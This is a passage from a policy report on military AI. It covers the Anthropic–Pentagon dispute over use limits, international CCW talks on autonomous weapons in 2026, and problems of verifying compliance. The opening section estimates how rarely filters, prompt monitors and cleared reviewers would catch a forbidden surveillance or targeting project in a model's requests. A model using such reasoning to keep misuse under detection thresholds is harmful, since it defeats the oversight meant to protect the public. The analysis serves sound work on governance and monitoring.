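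A model deployed only in the cloud can't control drones that have lost their radio link. But it could still choose targets from the data centre and send the coordinates to a hundred drones with working links. Filters would detect this only if the requests looked different from ordinary intelligence work, and someone would also have to review the results. Claude Gov's monitor already scores every prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

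Of the three, only employees with clearances could therefore reliably recognise a breach, because they can ask what a project is for, but there would be too few of them to read every request. As an invented example, suppose a classified system handles 2 million requests a day and ten employees each read 200 at random, or one request in 1,000 between them. If a forbidden surveillance project makes 500 requests, they have about a 39% chance of reading at least one. If only one in 20 of those requests would look suspicious out of context, their chance of noticing anything falls to about 2.5%. Reviewing whole projects would work much better, but the military would have to show them to the company.

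Secrecy laws could prevent a cleared engineer who finds a breach from reporting it to the company's own managers, let alone to journalists. The contract would need to name someone who can receive and act on such a report, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or a committee of Congress. The extracts OpenAI has published don't settle how this would work.

The Washington ruling also makes technical enforcement legally fragile, even where it would work. Filters and involved staff give a company more power over the model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If a supplier can be deemed a security risk for limiting what its product does, a company that controls live filters is an easier target than one that only has a contract. The Pentagon could accept such filters and later cite them as a danger.

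### Who should decide

The government's central argument is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put this in constitutional terms, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't plan properly when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions, an officer would need legal advice to work out which software could be used for which attack.

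Anthropic's case rests on the equally ordinary idea that nobody has to sell a product for a use they think is dangerous or wrong. A supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that he proposed the limits because Anthropic knows how its models fail, not because he wanted to second-guess military operations.

These arguments are hardest to judge where no law clearly applies. Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of phone location data for an entire American city and asks a model to predict who will organise protests outside a military base. Suppose also that no statute or court ruling clearly covers this. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department's own lawyers would decide whether to go ahead, probably in secret. The democratic argument is weak here because the voters' representatives in Congress haven't decided anything. The executive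 would be acting alone, and the people it was watching might never learn enough to object. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the Washington court that existing law is inadequate for this kind of analysis. A supplier's refusal at least makes the department look elsewhere, and may make the question public.

Suppose hundreds of drones, perhaps along with some piloted aircraft, attack an American base, and the Pentagon wants a model to assign interceptors faster than any crew could. Suppose also that no law requires a person to approve each shot. A supplier's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might well forbid this use, and the soldiers on the base would bear the consequences. The government has the better argument in this case. Its commanders know what will happen if nobody fires, and they can test the model against realistic attacks. If the supplier objects only that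 the model is unreliable, good test results should resolve the objection. Anthropic could have offered a limit that expires once the model passes an agreed test, which would have fitted its stated reason better than a fixed ban.

A supplier that thinks the use is wrong, not just unreliable, can still decline to take part. But suppliers can also use this right to set foolish limits. For example, a company could refuse to let investigators use its model on cases involving its own industry. Such a refusal does little harm while the buyer can go to a competitor, as Hegseth said he could. But if only one company has a model good enough for the task, its refusal comes close to the veto he complained about.

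Neither principle justifies everything the government did. If the Pentagon can't get the terms it wants, it can stop buying, and it has a fair reason to keep a restricted model out of weapons that other contractors build for it. But it doesn't need to stop a company that supplies its boots from using Claude. That part of the punishment could only deter other AI companies from refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the government would then get less honest advice about what their models can't do.

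Some members of Congress want to set the rules themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service. A statute on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would have the democratic authority that a supplier's policy lacks, and the government couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers. It would also apply when the Pentagon runs an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can block a use.

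## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

A treaty could limit many armies at once, whereas contracts and statutes that bind a single customer or government leave rival armies free to build what they like. States have mostly discussed a treaty in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

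### How the CCW works

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty. Its main text mostly covers procedure, such as how to join, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join and can decline the rest. Israel, for example, is not a party to the protocol on incendiary weapons. In 2023 Peru and 13 other delegations submitted a draft sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

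The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. One state can therefore block a new protocol, or even the start of negotiations on it. A state may have reasons to do this even though it could decline to join the finished protocol, because a protocol that most of the world accepts becomes a standard that allies, arms buyers and courts can also apply to states that haven't joined.

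The protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states agreed on it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. But it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, which few generals thought they needed, whereas many do want autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the *Guardian*'s observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, since the 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing munitions after fighting ends.

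### From the first meeting to a common text

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in each of the next three years, and at the end of 2016 a review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which every party can attend. In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to the weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and the technology should not be anthropomorphised. The principles aren't binding and don't settle whether new law is necessary.

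The group's instructions became more specific over time. In December 2021 a review conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The 2023 mandate was the group's first to last three years, and the parties hoped for a result by the end of 2025, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, but the group needed all three years.

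Other parts of the CCW did much less in that time. The parties' 2025 annual meeting shrank from three days to one. Delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Russia opposed all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions, which have no legal force, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and set up informal consultations in New York.

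These votes overstate support for a treaty, because a state can favour more discussion without wanting binding rules. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text. Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, about half of its membership.

### The report of September 2026

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September begins with the working definition discussed earlier and confirms that IHL applies. It prohibits the use of weapons that can't comply with IHL, and of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For example, if tests showed that a drone's software confuses tanks with tractors in fog, a commander could use the drone on a clear day, but in fog only if some other limit kept it away from tractors.

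The part on control requires "control and human judgement" and lists measures such as limits on a weapon's targets, area and time. The life-cycle measures, which apply before and after an army starts using a weapon, include legal reviews, realistic tests, training, and steps to reduce bias in the data and in operators' trust of the machine. The last part keeps responsibility with states and people, since nobody can transfer it to a machine.

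Most of this was already in the draft of December 2025, but the group weakened several passages on the way.

| Part | December 2025 draft | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | IHL applies "regardless of the technology used" | The chair removed the reference to technology, because some rules cover only particular weapons |
| Prohibitions | States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph |
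| Control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Life cycle | States should ensure that people understand a weapon's abilities and effects | States should ensure that people can understand them |
| Accountability | States must investigate and report possible violations, among other duties | The chair cut one of the last paragraphs to its essentials to avoid "interfering in internal matters" |

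The largest loss is the paragraph on manufacture. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language, but that "should" might have weakened duties states already have. He dropped the paragraph and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. Without it, the text forbids the use of a weapon that can't comply with IHL, but doesn't clearly forbid a state from building 10,000 of them and keeping them in a warehouse. The December draft would have allowed only the minimum needed for training and countermeasures, and would eventually have required states to give up even those.

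Although the drafts shrank in other ways, the July version added a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC (2026) welcomed. The December draft had used none of these words. Some delegations complained that IHL doesn't define them, and the chair kept the words and added an explanation.

Another change may narrow the law the text refers to. Human Rights Watch (2026) had welcomed the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" because it includes human rights law. When the chair presented the final report, he described the aim as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human rights law still applies during a war, but this wording would not cover police use of armed drones in peacetime.

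At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate regretted that "a few delegations" had introduced important deletions and some fundamental changes "at last minute", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis, and Brazil had warned that further dilution would be untenable. Armenia regretted that the text had no rule on transfers, which matter because a buyer can pass weapons on to others. All of them joined the consensus anyway. Under this procedure, states that want strong rules have little bargaining power, because rejecting a weak text leaves them with no text.

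Türkiye made the opposite reservation. According to a second United Nations transcript, it put on record before the adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one. Türkiye is right that the elements create no new obligations, because the report is a set of recommendations from a body that can't make law. Its opposition to a binding instrument was a preference, and nothing in the report prevents states from turning the elements into a treaty.

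The report ends by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st, a day late. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and later kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that delegates moved the talks into informal sessions to get around this. Countries that wanted binding rules softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

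Under the decision, the GGE will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The text doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The GGE is to recommend one or the other, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report from Japan.

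| State or group | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines, after five more years of talks |
| China | New rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone |
| United Kingdom | Work within the CCW that keeps broad support; EU diplomats counted it among those resisting binding rules |
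| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument", without insisting on a binding protocol |
| Peru | Co-sponsored the draft protocol of 2023; its ambassador led the committee preparing the subject |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |

Russia's position would restrict negotiations the most in practice. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called the CCW the best possible forum and said discussion elsewhere was "counterproductive". He also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If other states accepted this position, they would discuss autonomous weapons only where Russia can veto the result.

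The American position differs from Russia's mainly in offering some written guidelines. The United States already has its own directive on autonomous weapons, so it would have to change little to follow voluntary rules. Such rules might lead other armies to adopt reviews similar to the American ones, but they would not constrain a state that ignores them.

China's support for new rules is harder to interpret. In earlier papers it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, meaning those that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn to exceed their instructions. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and most of the weapons described earlier in this report can at least switch themselves off. A ban defined this way could therefore pass without affecting any drone that China plans to build.

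France and Germany wanted something that both camps could sign. A hybrid document might combine a binding ban on weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law with non-binding advice on testing and training. The ban would mostly repeat existing law and the advice would be optional, so the document could be weaker than it sounds. It would still give states an agreed text to cite when they object to a particular weapon.

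### A step forward or a failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", and the consensus rule did make an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but also compared it to a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

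The wording of the mandates gives this view some support. In 2021 the parties asked for possible measures, in 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they are asking for the instrument itself. The deadline is also much closer to the one year the seven states wanted than to the five years the United States proposed. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* complained of many obstacles from the military powers, but added that a protocol "remains a possibility". Russia, China and the United States are still taking part, which they would probably not do in a forum that could outvote them.

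Critics judge the outcome against what states had asked for. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. The Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, thought the decision only postponed the problem by two years. The law professor Ziegler (2026) described the outcome more neutrally in his title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

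The critics have the better argument. In September the group managed to agree on a complete set of elements, but several states, including Russia and Türkiye, don't want binding rules in any wording. Their opposition was a bigger obstacle than the drafting, and the new mandate gives them the same veto as before. Austria had warned that another round of deliberation wouldn't solve the remaining problems. Unless one of the objectors changes its mind by 2028, the group can recommend at most a non-binding text.

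Even if negotiations fully succeeded, the resulting protocol would take years to become law. A new CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force 33 months after its adoption. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and it took as long, it would apply from about August 2031, and only to the states that had joined. By then, armies would have had nearly five more years to buy these weapons and build their plans around them.

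### Leaving the CCW, as with mines and cluster munitions

States frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule can negotiate elsewhere, as they have done twice. In 1996 CCW members restricted anti-personnel landmines but didn't ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated under rules that allowed a vote if consensus failed, and 122 states signed in December 1997. In November 2006 CCW members did not agree to start talks on a treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008.

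Both treaties were negotiated quickly because no single state could block them. Russia and China stayed out of both sets of talks. The United States took part in the final negotiations on mines but declined to sign when it didn't get the exceptions it wanted, notably for Korea. None of the three has joined either treaty. Even so, the treaties influenced some states that hadn't joined. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Such restraint can give way when a state feels threatened. In 2024 Washington decided to send these mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the mine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

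This approach is less promising for autonomous weapons. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of farmers and children who had lost legs, often years after a war. Victims of a badly chosen drone strike look like victims of any other strike, and investigators may not be able to tell whether software picked the target. Mines were also old, cheap and of modest value to the strongest armies, which now expect autonomous weapons to decide battles.

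A treaty without the great powers could still have some effect, because its members might include countries that make sensors, engines or software for other countries' weapons. If Belgium joined, it would probably have to stop its companies from supplying parts for a drone that hunts people, even if the buyer was an ally outside the treaty. European members of NATO might hesitate to join, partly because the same rule could complicate joint operations. Switzerland, which wants negotiations to begin, still considers the CCW the most suitable forum.

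The fear of being bypassed can also affect talks inside the CCW. A state that objects to a treaty but expects the others to leave may prefer a modest protocol that it helped to write. The threat to leave works only if enough states would carry it out, and none of the seven that led the push in November is a large military power.

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly could open negotiations by a majority vote instead of waiting for one country to host talks. It did so for nuclear weapons, and in July 2017 a conference adopted a ban by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban has not eliminated any warheads.

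The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful example. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. If the experts finish a good text in 2028 and one or two states block it, supporters could also take it to the General Assembly. This would work less well if the objectors included the United States and several of its allies, because the treaty is about their weapons.

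The Assembly could also consider uses of autonomous weapons outside war. The CCW doesn't cover policing, so a CCW protocol wouldn't apply to a police drone that fires on a crowd. Switzerland has pointed out that some of the problems lie outside armed conflict and IHL. But a wider treaty would take longer to negotiate and give states more to disagree about.

### Political declarations

Governments can also make commitments without a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

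The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise legal reviews, well-trained operators, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

A declaration has two advantages over the Geneva text. Governments can agree on one in months, and it can cover all military uses of AI. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve, like the Lavender system in Gaza, falls outside the Geneva definition but within the scope of these declarations. However, a government can easily abandon a declaration without breaking any law. Declarations are useful for spreading good practice among armies that already want to behave well.

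### What an inspector could check

Members of any treaty would need a way to tell whether the others were complying. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit factories, count containers and take samples. But someone who inspected an autonomous drone would find a camera, a processor and a motor, which a piloted drone also has. The relevant difference is whether the software is allowed to choose a target on its own.

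Random inspections can detect banned hardware, but not software that an army removes before inspectors arrive. In an invented example, an army has secretly fitted 200 of its 10,000 drones (2%) with hardware that lets them hunt people. Inspectors who test 50 drones at random have a 64% chance of finding at least one modified drone, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.64. If autonomy is instead a file that technicians can install in ten minutes, the army can delete it before the visit, reducing the chance of detection to zero, and install it on all 10,000 drones afterwards.

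Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's code, but few armies would agree, because an enemy could use it to learn how to fool the weapon. Türkiye has recorded its view that the September report doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Even if an army did share its code, reading it might not be enough. If a drone recognises targets with a neural network, its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and a test in one landscape may not predict what it does in another. Inspectors would also need proof that the army used the same version of the code in combat.

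Records of actual attacks look more promising. A weapon could store what its sensors detected, who approved the target and when, in a form that would reveal any alteration. The July draft's traceability requirement is a step toward such records. But the state that carried out the attack would own the records and could withhold them, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own copy unless it has already transmitted the data.

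Outsiders can sometimes infer that weapons are choosing their own targets without having access to them. If 2,000 drones attack at once and the army is known to have only 50 pilots, people can't have chosen each target. If drones under heavy jamming keep switching from one vehicle to another, software is probably choosing. Spotting either sign requires good intelligence, and mass use is easier to detect this way than a few hidden attacks. A careful violator could also claim that its pilots had selected every target before launch.

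A treaty could be worthwhile even if compliance is hard to verify. The laws of war have always relied mostly on discipline, publicity and trials after the event. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The difference is probably how much a state expects to gain by cheating. States would be strongly tempted to break a ban on weapons that could win a battle, so negotiators would do best to begin with rules whose violation is visible, such as a ban on selling or openly deploying drones that target people.

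### Whether a treaty would bind AI companies

None of the drafts imposes duties directly on a company. The December version stated that IHL "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", and it did not mention companies. It would affect companies such as Anthropic or Anduril only through the laws, orders and contracts of the governments they deal with.

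The deleted paragraph on manufacture would have affected companies more than any other. It addressed states, but a state can hardly promise not to manufacture a weapon while its arms industry keeps making it. Members would have had to ban private production by law, as they did after the mine treaty, which requires criminal penalties. The remaining references to development are much vaguer. Türkiye's statement adds that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

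Some of the other parts could affect developers indirectly. An army that has to test a weapon realistically and understand its limits will need information from whoever built the software. It could demand test results, warnings about known errors and notice of every update as conditions of purchase. According to UNODA's programme, the Stockholm institute SIPRI made this point at an event during the March session, calling procurement the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together. The contract would bind the supplier to these conditions, but a buyer that didn't care about the rules could leave them out.

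The draft text would apply even less directly to a general-purpose language model. If an army connected one to a fleet of drones and let it choose their targets, the model and the drones would form a lethal autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition, which covers combinations of weapons and technological components. The army would have to review the combination and answer for its effects, but the draft would not require the model's developer to refuse the sale, monitor the use or report what it saw. If the army had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer might not even know that the model was part of a weapon.
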